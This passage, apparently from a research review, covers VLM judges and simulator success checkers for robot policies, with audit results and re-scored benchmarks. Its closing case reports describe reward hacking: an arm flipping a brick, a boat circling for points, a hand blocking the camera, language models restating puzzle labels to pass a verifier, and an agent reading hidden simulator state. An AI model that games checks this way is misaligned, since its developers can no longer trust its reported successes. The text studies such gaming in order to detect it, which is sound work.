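| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The average covers 13 sources because the remaining one contains only failures. None of the 13 models scored above 0.60 on assembly. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models do well when they can judge the result from which object moved, but perform close to chance when it depends on whether two things are touching. In an image of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might have shown whether the task succeeded, but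 the models received only images.

Whether a score of 0.77 is good enough can depend on how the model is used. Suppose a model accepts 77% of successes and rejects 77% of failures, and a developer uses it to select training data from 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeds 10% of the time. The model accepts 77 of the 100 successes and 207 of the 900 failures, so 73% of the selected attempts are failures. If the policy succeeded half the time, failures would make up 23% of the selected attempts.

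Such a model is riskier as a training reward because its errors about contact are systematic. A policy could repeatedly earn the reward by stopping the peg just short of the hole.

A judge's accuracy on one set of recordings also does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. Navasardyan and colleagues note that an earlier project, WorldGym, measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on attempts from a single robot-learning project, compared with 0.69 across their own sources. Wan and colleagues report that one judge's accuracy on the same tasks differed by eight percentage points between recorded video and video that another model had generated.

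*FailBench* tested two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024. Stronger models exist and may score above 0.77. The large differences between kinds of task are more likely to persist, because a better model still can't see a contact that the camera doesn't show.

### A leaning towards "success"

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and found that when the images were unclear, the model tended to assume success unless it saw proof of failure. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. In another, the model answered "success" even though only one of three cameras seemed to show the gripper holding the grapes, and the other two clearly showed them still on the table.

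This evidence is informal. Most of the reasoning the researchers read came from one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and they followed no fixed procedure in choosing what to read. In the source that contains only failures, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of the 30 attempts as successes in the main comparison and 13 in a later run, while Gemma accepted eight. Not all judges lean towards accepting failures, as two specialised models, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, answered "failure" almost regardless of the input.

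More reasoning did not seem to help. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Combining judges helped little, even though the models mostly made different mistakes. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and the vote scored only 0.55 on assembly.

Focusing the images on the relevant area had a clearer effect. The researchers had Gemini mark the part of the picture that would settle the outcome, cropped the images from fixed cameras to that area, and asked it to judge the outcome from the cropped images. Its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and the benefit varied widely between sources. Gemma had the best assembly score in these tests, 0.65, when everything outside the marked area was blacked out.

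### Why specialised judges did worse

RoboReward, introduced by Lee and colleagues, is one of the larger efforts to train a model specifically to judge robots. It has about 45,000 training examples and 2,800 test examples that people verified. The test recordings have quality scores from 1 to 5, which can distinguish a near miss from an attempt that achieved nothing. Wan and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues found, in the same work, that leading general-purpose models made serious errors on tasks that people judge easily, overrating some attempts and underrating others. One model counted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

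Yet RoboReward-8B scored 0.62 on *FailBench*, below the 0.68 of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the general model it is based on. All five specialised judges scored below their starting models, though the difference was negligible for two of them, including Guardian. Guardian did better than its starting model on the two sources from its own developers but worse on the other 11, where it scored 0.60 against 0.64. It had apparently learned to recognise failure in one collection of recordings and become somewhat less accurate on others.

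Published accuracy figures can hide a model's bias toward one answer. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported that it was right 80.6% of the time, but 79.7% of their test recordings showed failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done nearly as well. *FailBench* includes a balanced selection of the same recordings, on which RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

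The reference labels have errors too. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their recordings and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels, leaving most of the collection unchecked. For the two simulated sources, the labels come from the simulator's own success checker, so a model that rejects an attempt the checker accepted is marked wrong even if the checker was mistaken.

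### What a learned judge can do that a rule cannot

Nobody has a short, reliable program for deciding whether a shirt is neatly folded or a kitchen is tidy, even with access to every variable in a simulator. A learned model needs only examples or a sentence describing the goal. The same model can also evaluate a new task or a different robot without new code, though researchers need to measure its accuracy again in each case.

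A learned judge can be useful on real robots without always being right. *π∗0.6* trains robots using a learned progress estimate, which predicts how many steps remain until success. Wan and colleagues report that the full training method more than doubled the robots' throughput on the hardest household tasks and roughly halved their failure rate. AutoEval tests policies on real robots for 24 hours without supervision, using a trained classifier to judge the final scene.

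A judge that watches the whole attempt might also notice something a rule leaves out. A check that a can is next to a pot returns true even if the arm knocked a glass off the table on the way. Several benchmarks now test safety separately from success, and Wan and colleagues find that, across these benchmarks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. A VLM could in principle report the broken glass without a rule about glasses, but the model whose reasoning Navasardyan and colleagues read also accepted attempts in which a bowl lay upside down throughout or a knife blocked the opening. A developer who cares about such problems should ask the model about them explicitly and measure how often its answers are right.

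In a simulator, a state check is the better first choice for any condition that a few lines of code can express. A learned judge makes more errors, but it is worth using when the condition is too vague to code or the necessary variables do not exist.

| | State check | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exact simulator variables, including ones the agent can't observe | Images or video, usually with a written instruction |
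| Cost | Someone must write a rule for each task; running it costs almost nothing | Often no new code, but possibly training data, and a model run for every verdict |
| Range of tasks | Conditions that someone can define in terms of stored variables | Almost anything people can describe or demonstrate, on real robots as well |
| Typical errors | The rule omits a condition or tests the wrong one, and gives the same wrong answer every time | Misread contact, hidden objects and unfamiliar scenes; some models favour one answer |
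| Ease of inspection | A person can read the rule and test it on chosen states | A person can test it on labelled recordings, but any written reasoning may describe things that are not there |
| Behaviour under training | The agent can learn to exploit a gap, which a person can then find and close in the code | The agent can learn to produce misleading images; correcting this may need new training data, and the error rate needs measuring again |

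## Audits of success checkers in robot simulators

A state check is ordinary code, so a researcher can read it and look for situations where it gives the wrong answer. Benchmark developers seldom publish what such a search finds. Wan and colleagues found that papers report a success checker's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces. Two audits have since looked for checker errors in robot simulators. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 142 tasks, and *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined seven benchmarks by hand. Both found checkers that accept unfinished tasks and checkers that reject finished ones.

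Developers usually test a checker on demonstrations. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, runs a scripted expert on each starting arrangement and keeps only the arrangements on which the expert passes. This shows that the checker accepts one way of doing the task. A learned policy may stop halfway or do the task differently, and so reach states that the expert never reaches.

### How SimAudit finds an error

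Song and colleagues' pipeline, SimAudit, works in four stages. An agent built on a language model first reads the instruction and the code, including the checker, every function it calls and the loop that runs the evaluation. The agent then describes what must be true of the scene when the task is done, using only the instruction, and separately describes what the checker accepts, using only the code. Writing the descriptions separately keeps the agent from basing its idea of the task on the checker's conditions. In one RoboTwin task, "place object stand", the robot has to put an object such as a computer mouse on a stand. The checker requires only that the object be less than 3 cm from the stand horizontally and that both grippers have received the command to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

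In the second stage, the agent compares the descriptions and proposes up to four states that the checker would probably misclassify. For each state, it predicts the checker's result, predicts that a person would judge the opposite, and names the line of code responsible. One of the states it proposed for this task was an object held above the stand but never set down.

The agent then writes a short program that creates the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible. For the stand, the program made the robot grasp a mouse, carry it over the stand and lift it, then commanded the gripper to open. The checker returned false before the command and true on the next physics step. The episode ended as a success with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

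An agent can correctly predict what the code returns and still be wrong about how the scene looks. For example, the program might have put an object below the table top. SimAudit therefore runs each program again and renders the scene from several angles. A VLM that did not write the program then decides whether the checker's verdict is wrong. It receives the instruction, the images and the verdict at each frame, but not the code. It also rejects states that the robot could not have reached, such as an object floating in the air because the program put it there.

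### From 568 guesses to 61 defects

The agent proposed four states, the maximum, for each of the 142 tasks, for a total of 568. The checker returned the predicted verdict in 183 of these states. The reviewer rejected about two thirds of the 183, and removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty are false acceptances and 21 are false rejections. Twenty-five of RoboTwin's 50 tasks have at least one defect.

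Song and colleagues explain why states were rejected on RoboTwin, where 91 were reviewed. In 37 cases, the state existed only because the program had moved an object directly into place. In 19, the pictures contradicted the agent's claim or showed a reasonable success, and in three, they did not show the claimed state. One was a duplicate, leaving 31 defects. Without the review, the audit would have reported about three times as many defects, most of them false.

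Two people then examined all 61 defects and agreed that the checker was wrong each time. This human check matters because VLMs often misjudge contact between objects, as Navasardyan and colleagues found. The two annotators also found no real defects in a random sample of 50 of the roughly 120 states the reviewer had rejected, although a sample of that size could easily miss a few. The audit took an average of 18 minutes and $0.78 in model fees per task, and the fees for all three benchmarks came to about $111.

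### Five causes

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause. The table gives an example of each cause and the number of defects in the three benchmarks. RoboCasa365 simulates kitchen tasks, and RoboDojo combines simulated and real-robot tests.

| Cause | Example | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | "Shake bottle" accepts a bottle that the robot lifts 3 cm and never shakes | 10 | 7 | 0 |
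| Unstated requirement | "Pick dual bottles" rejects two bottles picked up away from the centre of the table | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Proxy signal | The mouse counts as placed because the gripper has received the command to open | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Transient success | A stack of three blocks passes while it is toppling | 1 | 2 | 0 |
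| All defects | | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| False acceptances | | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| False rejections | | 11 | 1 | 9 |

The cause of an error usually determines whether it is a false acceptance or a false rejection. In this audit, every missing condition, loose region and transient success led to a false acceptance, and every unstated requirement led to a false rejection. Only the proxy signals caused both, with ten false acceptances and six false rejections.

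Nearly all the proxy errors occur because RoboTwin's checkers read the gripper's last commanded opening instead of the actual position of its fingers. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) had also noticed this while auditing the simulator's physics in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. A command above 0.8 counts as open and one below 0.2 counts as closed. In "place empty cup", a policy can stand the cup on its coaster, let go and move the arm away, but the checker keeps returning failure if the last command was 0.7.

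Checking the gripper command also produces false acceptances because the fingers need time to move. The checker returns true on the first physics step after the command to open and ends the episode. Ten of RoboTwin's defects are successes recorded while the robot still holds the object, eight because of the gripper command and two because the checker has no condition for release. When Song and colleagues let these ten programs run on, the object ended up in the right place every time. The successes were therefore recorded too early, but whether they were also wrong depends on whether the policy would have let go, which can't be determined from the recording.

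Ending the episode early can also hide a failure. In "stack blocks three", the check allows each block to overhang the one below by a certain amount, but the overhangs add up. The stack passes the check and the benchmark records a success, but the stack is falling within 60 milliseconds.

### Why the three benchmarks err in different directions

Many of RoboCasa365's checkers call the same few helper functions to decide whether one object is in or on another. These functions test only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as in it, and an upside-down mug under the spout of a coffee machine counts as ready for coffee. Every checker that calls these functions is lenient in the same way, which explains why 17 of the benchmark's 18 defects are false acceptances.

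RoboDojo's checkers more often include conditions that the instruction does not mention, usually about an object's orientation. One rejects a figure 8 that has been rotated 180 degrees, although it looks the same. Others reject an operator tile and a tape measure after the same rotation. A check that compares the object's final pose with a reference pose will produce this result unless it allows for symmetry.

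RoboTwin's checkers accept many failed attempts and reject many successful ones. Success rates are too high in RoboCasa365 and partly so in RoboTwin, but too low in RoboDojo, so simulated rates are not generally too high. Gupta and Joshi similarly found that in language-model training, the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the type of checker. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones.

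### Re-scoring released policies

An error that an auditor can stage might never occur in practice. To measure how often such errors do occur, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and ran the original and repaired versions side by side on the same attempts by publicly released policies. They let each attempt continue after the original checker had accepted it, so that a policy about to release an object had time to do so.

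| Policy | Benchmark | Original success rate | Success rate after repair | Successes reversed | Failures reversed | Attempts with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| LingBot-VA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Evo-1 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| X-VLA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
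| π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| GR00T N1.5, all training data | RoboCasa365 | 41.2% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | RoboCasa365 | 37.7% | 33.8% | 12.2% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Rex-M1 | RoboDojo | 35.5% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| VPP | RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 9.1% |

In the π0.5 row, the original checkers accepted 46.2% of attempts, and the repair reversed 10.2% of those verdicts, or 4.7% of all attempts. The checkers rejected the other 53.8%, and the repair reversed 1.6% of those verdicts, or 0.9% of all attempts. The new success rate is therefore 46.2 − 4.7 + 0.9 ≈ 42.4%, which matches the reported 42.3% apart from rounding. Verdicts changed in 5.6% of attempts, but the success rate fell by only 3.9 points because some of the changes cancelled out.

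On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, Song and colleagues ran only tasks in which they had found a defect, 13 on the first and 11 on the second. VPP's 9.1% is therefore the rate on faulty tasks, and the rate over the whole benchmark would be lower if the remaining checkers are sound. Two other policies on RoboCasa365 had no verdicts changed, even on the faulty tasks.

Averages also hide large errors on individual tasks. In RoboTwin's "click bell" task, the robot should press a bell. X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% under the repaired checker, because in most attempts its gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. π0.5's success rate fell to zero. The simulator can report a point of contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, and the original checker counted this as a press.

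LingBot-VA kept all its successes on the bell, which suggests that the defect affects some policies much more than others. But LingBot-VA's sample is small. Its eight changed verdicts made up 3.1% of its attempts, which implies about 260 attempts, or roughly five per task, compared with about 20 per task for each of the other four policies.

Errors from rejecting successful attempts can be just as large as those from accepting failed ones. In "move stapler pad", the original checker counted none of Evo-1's attempts as successes, while the repaired checker accepted most of them. In those attempts, the stapler lay on the pad but was a few degrees off an angle that the original checker required and the instruction did not specify.

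The number of defects with a given cause is a poor guide to how many verdicts they change. Reading the gripper command accounts for nearly half of RoboTwin's defects, but across the five policies it caused only 15 of the 175 false acceptances that the repair corrected. Most policies presumably let go of the object a moment later, so the repaired checker accepted them too. Accepting a press without contact caused 92, all in three tasks. Accepting transient success caused another 50, although the audit had found only one such defect on RoboTwin.

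### The manual audit

Chen and colleagues became suspicious when accelerated versions of a robot policy scored higher than the original on some tasks. The acceleration methods skip or reuse part of the policy's computation, which should at best leave its behaviour unchanged. The researchers took the policy π0.5 and three accelerated versions, which ran between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast, and looked for tasks where the faster versions scored higher. They plotted each object's path against the region that the checker accepts, and watched videos only where the plot looked odd, because recording every attempt would have made the evaluation 85% slower. When they found a fault, they searched for the same kind in other tasks and benchmarks.

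Chen and colleagues found 22 bugs and four design limitations in RoboTwin, RoboCasa, RoboDojo, VLABench, LIBERO and its extensions LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Only some of these are errors in a success checker. Nine bugs are mismatches between the instruction, the checker and the demonstrations, six concern how the benchmark sets up the task, and seven prevent researchers from repeating a test under the same conditions. Song and colleagues say the audit did not cover RoboDojo, but Chen and colleagues list a bug there.

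In the RoboTwin task "put bottles dustbin", the robot should pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. An accelerated version of one policy knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it, and the attempt counted as a success because the bottle rolled into the region that the checker tests. When Chen and colleagues also required the gripper to have been above the bin just before the bottle entered, the accelerated version's success rate fell from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's rate stayed at 24%.

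Other attempts counted as successes before the robot moved. In RoboCasa's "ArrangeDrinkware", the robot has to move objects from one counter to another, but the program that sets up the scene could choose the same counter as the start and the destination. Excluding those scenes lowered π0.5's success rate from 20% to zero, so all of its apparent successes probably came from them.

A wrong instruction can instead cause a policy to fail for doing what it was told. The instruction for one LIBERO-PRO task was to turn on the stove, but the checker required the stove to be off. The program had taken the instruction from an old file name instead of the updated task definition.

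The four design limitations are checkers that ignore how an object reached its target, fixed distance thresholds, unrealistic masses, and simulated controllers that smooth out jerky movements. Changing a distance threshold can change which policy scores higher. In "scan object", the original policy scored 31% and one accelerated version scored 36% when the permitted sideways error was 25 mm. At 50 mm, the original scored 58% and the accelerated version 50%, and there is no reason in the task instruction to prefer either threshold.

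Many objects in RoboTwin are far too light. The hammer weighs 1 gram and the fan weighs 10. In the "place fan" task, the fastest version of the policy scored 61% and the original scored 40%. With the fan at a more realistic 600 grams, the fast version scored 33% and the original 38%. A grasp near the edge could hold the light fan, but the heavy one slipped. The checker correctly reported where the fan ended up, but the fast version's higher score depended on the fan's unrealistically low mass.

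### Why only one audit reversed rankings

Song and colleagues found that the repairs did not change the ranking of the policies on any of the three benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues reported several reversals. The two results are compatible because the audits compared different things.

Song and colleagues ranked policies by their average over many tasks. On RoboTwin, the five policies ranged from 46% to 94%, and each lost between 2.7 and 3.9 points. The two closest policies were 0.8 points apart and both lost 3.1, so losses this similar could not change the order. Chen and colleagues compared four versions of one policy on single tasks, where the versions were often only a few points apart. They chose many of the tasks because an accelerated version had done surprisingly well on them, which makes a correction more likely to favour the original version. They also changed more than the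 checkers. The reversal on "place fan" came from changing the fan's mass, and others came from a new score that penalises jerky movements.

Some of the reversals are also very small. The paper's abstract mentions a task on which the original policy moved from last to first. The correction raised its success rate from 0.4% to 53.2%, but it had been tied for last by only 0.2 points, and afterwards it led by only 0.4. On "place shoe", removing an unstated requirement about the direction of the toe moved the original policy from 3 points behind the fastest version to 5 points ahead. RoboTwin's rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 attempts per task, so few that chance alone could produce a gap of a few points. Not every correction favoured the original policy. On one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, the fastest version led by 9.0% to 8.6% before the correction and by 22.2% to 20.0% after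 it.

The unchanged rankings in SimAudit were not all secure either. On RoboDojo, each policy attempted 11 tasks in ten layouts each, for a total of 110 attempts. Rex-M1's percentages correspond to 39 successes before the repair and 44 after it, and VPP's correspond to 33 and 43. One more success after the repair would have tied VPP with Rex-M1 for first place.

### A correct check on a faulty simulation

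Zhou and colleagues studied a source of wrong results that can't be found by reading the checker's code. In RoboTwin's "place can basket" task, a policy put a can inside a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out of the basket, so the checker correctly reported that the basket was empty.

The physics engine had calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm, although the two were not touching, and immediately pushed them apart. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included a sudden movement like this. When the researchers replayed the affected attempts with a limit on how fast the engine could separate objects, the policy's success rate rose from 83.1%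 to 87.3%.

The same fault affects RoboTwin's own scripted expert. The benchmark runs the expert to check that a task is possible from each starting arrangement, and skips the arrangements on which the expert fails. On "place can basket", the fault appeared in 16 of the 22 skipped arrangements, so the check was removing possible tasks.

### Why one agent failed 413 times

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of one agent's failures involved a success condition missing from the instruction or a check that contradicted the instruction. The agent was Claude Code, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and it controlled simulated robots by writing its own programs. It received the instruction and the robot's sensor data, but it could not read the simulator's state or the success check, and it had seen no demonstrations of the tasks. *When the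 World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programs written by language models, repeats the figure.

Chu and colleagues read the records of 413 failed attempts. For each one, they worked out what the success check required, compared that with the final state the agent had measured, and assigned the failure a single cause.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Unstated criterion | Check contradicts instruction | Both together |
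|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 104 | 42 | 17 | 57% |
| CaP-Bench | 7 | 1 | 0 | 14% |
| RoboCasa365 | 302 | 36 | 2 | 13% |
| All | 413 | 79 | 19 | 24% |

The one-quarter figure is an average across very different benchmarks. On LIBERO-PRO, more than half of the failures had one of these two causes. On RoboCasa365, the agent failed far more often for other reasons, such as doors that swung shut and objects its gripper could not hold.

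The clearest errors are checks that contradict the instruction or require something physically impossible. One instruction asked for the left moka pot on the stove, but the check tested the position of the other pot. The agent put the correct pot within 1.2 mm of the burner's centre and was still marked as failing, as it was in nine of the ten versions of this task. In eight other attempts, the check required a mug 100 mm wide to be in a slot 55 mm wide.

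The 79 failures with an unstated criterion are more mixed. In seven attempts, the agent laid a bottle stably on a wine rack, but the check required the bottle's base to lie within a 22 mm band at the foot of the rack. In 14 others, it pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm, but the check required more than 140 mm. A person might call a drawer open at 136 mm but hesitate at 62 mm. Another 17 attempts failed because the agent's last measurement was less precise than the check, for example when it judged a slightly open drawer to be shut. In those cases the check may well have been right. The figure of 98 is therefore an upper limit on the number of false rejections that Chu and colleagues found. If all 59 such failures on LIBERO-PRO had counted as successes, the agent's success rate there would have been 94.4% instead of 87.0%.

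These errors probably affect a policy trained on demonstrations less. Chu and colleagues examined 50 demonstrations of the drawer task and found that people typically pulled the drawer out 156 mm of a possible 160 mm. A policy that imitates them will usually pass the 140 mm threshold, even if no one specifies that threshold. The same check can therefore have a low false-rejection rate for one policy and a high rate for another.

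Chu and colleagues read only the agent's failures, so their analysis can uncover false rejections but not false acceptances, which would be among the successes that nobody checked in the same way. They also studied a single model and assigned the causes by judgment. They could not settle the cause of five LIBERO-PRO failures, which they counted as unstated criteria.

### How many defects remain

Neither audit estimates how many errors it missed. Song and colleagues measured how often a reported defect was real, but they would have needed checkers with known errors to measure how many real defects SimAudit finds. The pipeline stopped at four proposals per task, and for 385 of the 568 proposals it never obtained the predicted verdict. Some of those may have been real defects that the agent's program failed to reproduce. SimAudit also did not cover LIBERO, whose success checks researchers often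 use to train policies.

The two audits report different faults in three of the same RoboTwin tasks, which suggests that each missed something. In "put bottles dustbin", Chen and colleagues describe the bottle that rolled in, and Song and colleagues describe a checker that never tests whether the robot has let go. In "place bread skillet", Chen and colleagues found that the checker ignores which arm the robot uses, and Song and colleagues again found no test for release.

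Two audits found opposite faults in the checker for the third task, "adjust bottle". Chen and colleagues found that it requires the bottle to end up on a particular side, although the instruction asks the robot only to grasp and lift it. Song and colleagues found that it omits a required orientation. The two groups may have read different wordings of the instruction, since RoboTwin uses a language model to write many versions of each one. If so, no single checker could be right for all of them.

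### When the faulty check is also the reward

The re-scoring measures how often existing policies benefit from a defect, but not how training on the faulty check would affect a policy. Some policies are already trained this way. *eRLT* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that uses RoboTwin's success checks as the reward, including the one for "adjust bottle". The agent receives −1 for every step until the check returns true, so it would earn more by not orienting the bottle if that saved steps.

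The bell task illustrates how a faulty checker could affect training. X-VLA passed the original check in 95% of its attempts but pressed the bell in only 20%. If all the real presses were among the accepted attempts and every accepted attempt earned the same reward, imitating the accepted attempts would raise the share of real presses only from 20% to 20/95, or 21%, while the reported success rate rose to 100%. With the softmax gradient described earlier, real presses would eventually become rarer. A real network might behave differently, since learning to approach the bell more accurately could also make it touch the bell more often. Neither audit tested this by training a policy on a faulty checker.

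## Case reports: agents that passed the check without doing the task

Other researchers have trained agents on faulty checks, mostly by accident, and described what the agents learned. The best-known reports date from 2016 and 2017 and involve a simulated arm, a boat in a video game and a simulated hand. Two reports from 2026 involve language models, one solving logic puzzles and the other writing programs for a simulated robot.

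### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm never learned the task when it was rewarded only for stacked bricks, so the researchers added rewards for subgoals. In the published version, the reward at each step is 0.125 when the gripper is close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked.

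The height check substitutes for testing whether the arm has grasped the brick, because Popov and colleagues reason that the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. But while designing the rewards, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the bottom face. Flipping the brick raises its bottom face, so the check counted the brick as grasped when nothing was holding it.

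Popov and colleagues show the behaviour in a video but don't say how they corrected it. Presumably they measured from another point. Their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

The paper mentions two other failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The arm was holding the brick both times, so a more accurate grasp check would not have helped.

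### The boat that didn't finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

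The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Like the circling bicycle, it earned more reward this way than by reaching the goal. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The game counted the targets correctly, but OpenAI mistakenly used the total as a measure of racing. A separate check for crossing the finish line would have exposed the mistake. In its post, OpenAI suggests several remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or asking people to rate its attempts, but doesn't report trying any of them on this game.

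### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on work with DeepMind, reports a similar failure with a learned reward instead of a handwritten one. The reward came from a network trained on a person's choices between pairs of short clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The person saw the scene from a single angle and, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains, could not tell whether the robot was holding the object.

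The error began with the people whose choices trained the network. They preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, the network learned that preference, and the agent maximised the network's score. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The simulator stored the positions of the hand and the object, so a state check could have distinguished a grasp from a hand hovering in front of the camera. But the purpose of the research was to train agents without access to a programmed reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, presents the research in full.

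### Labels instead of a rule

According to Wan and colleagues, only language models, not robot policies, have so far been shown to learn to pass a final-state check without doing the task. The brick case comes close, but its faulty check rewarded a subgoal, and Popov and colleagues mention the failure only in passing. The language-model evidence comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 logic puzzles.

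Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program applies the model's answer to the same trains and accepts it if every label comes out right. The program reads a small set of facts instead of a physics simulator, but it has the same kind of gap as a state check with a missing condition, because it doesn't test whether the answer is a general rule.

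Some models passed by restating the labels in the puzzle. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties the same, and tested each answer again. An answer that lists particular trains then fails, while a rule about red cars still works.

| Model | Answers that passed only the original check, out of 1,000 | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a general rule |
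|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 13 | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without reinforcement learning on automatic checks | 0 | 0–14% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning on automatic checks. Every model that used it probably had such training, though the researchers only presume this for the GPT models. But some models with this training never used the shortcut, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the cases. The two 32B Olmo models are more closely comparable. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training than Olmo 3, used the shortcut 13 times, and Olmo 3 never used it.

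The strongest evidence is an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7B Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check that renames the objects. They scored both models with both checks. The first model's two scores rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The second model's gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle, with one run per check, but the runs differed only in the check, so the check is the likely cause of the first model's gap.

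The model may have learned the shortcut before this training began. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which also discusses the puzzles, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify hacking that a model learned in earlier training. The gap also appeared late, which would fit a behaviour that was rare at first and then became more common.

### Two disqualified robot programs

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) tests an agent called FAEA, which runs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard toolkit for programming agents. FAEA writes a program to move a simulated arm, runs it, examines the result and revises the program until the success check returns true or the agent gives up. The model's weights do not change, so any pressure to exploit the check comes from repeated attempts, not training.

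FAEA passed the success check on all 50 Meta-World tasks, but the researchers counted only 48 successes. They disqualified one program for reading Meta-World's internal state and another for searching exhaustively through possible final poses.

Tsui and colleagues objected to the two programs' methods but say that both completed their tasks, so neither was a false acceptance. It was not obvious which methods were allowed, since the permitted interface already gave FAEA the exact positions of objects, and the main experiment set no limit on the number of attempts. The prompt told the agent not to "cheat or reference other tasks" but didn't define cheating.

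The researchers found the two programs by having another AI agent review the records of successful attempts for suspicious patterns, then inspecting the flagged records themselves. They did not check a sample of the unflagged records, so nobody knows how many violations the agent missed. Even a sample with no violations would not have ruled them out. If five of the 48 remaining successes had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

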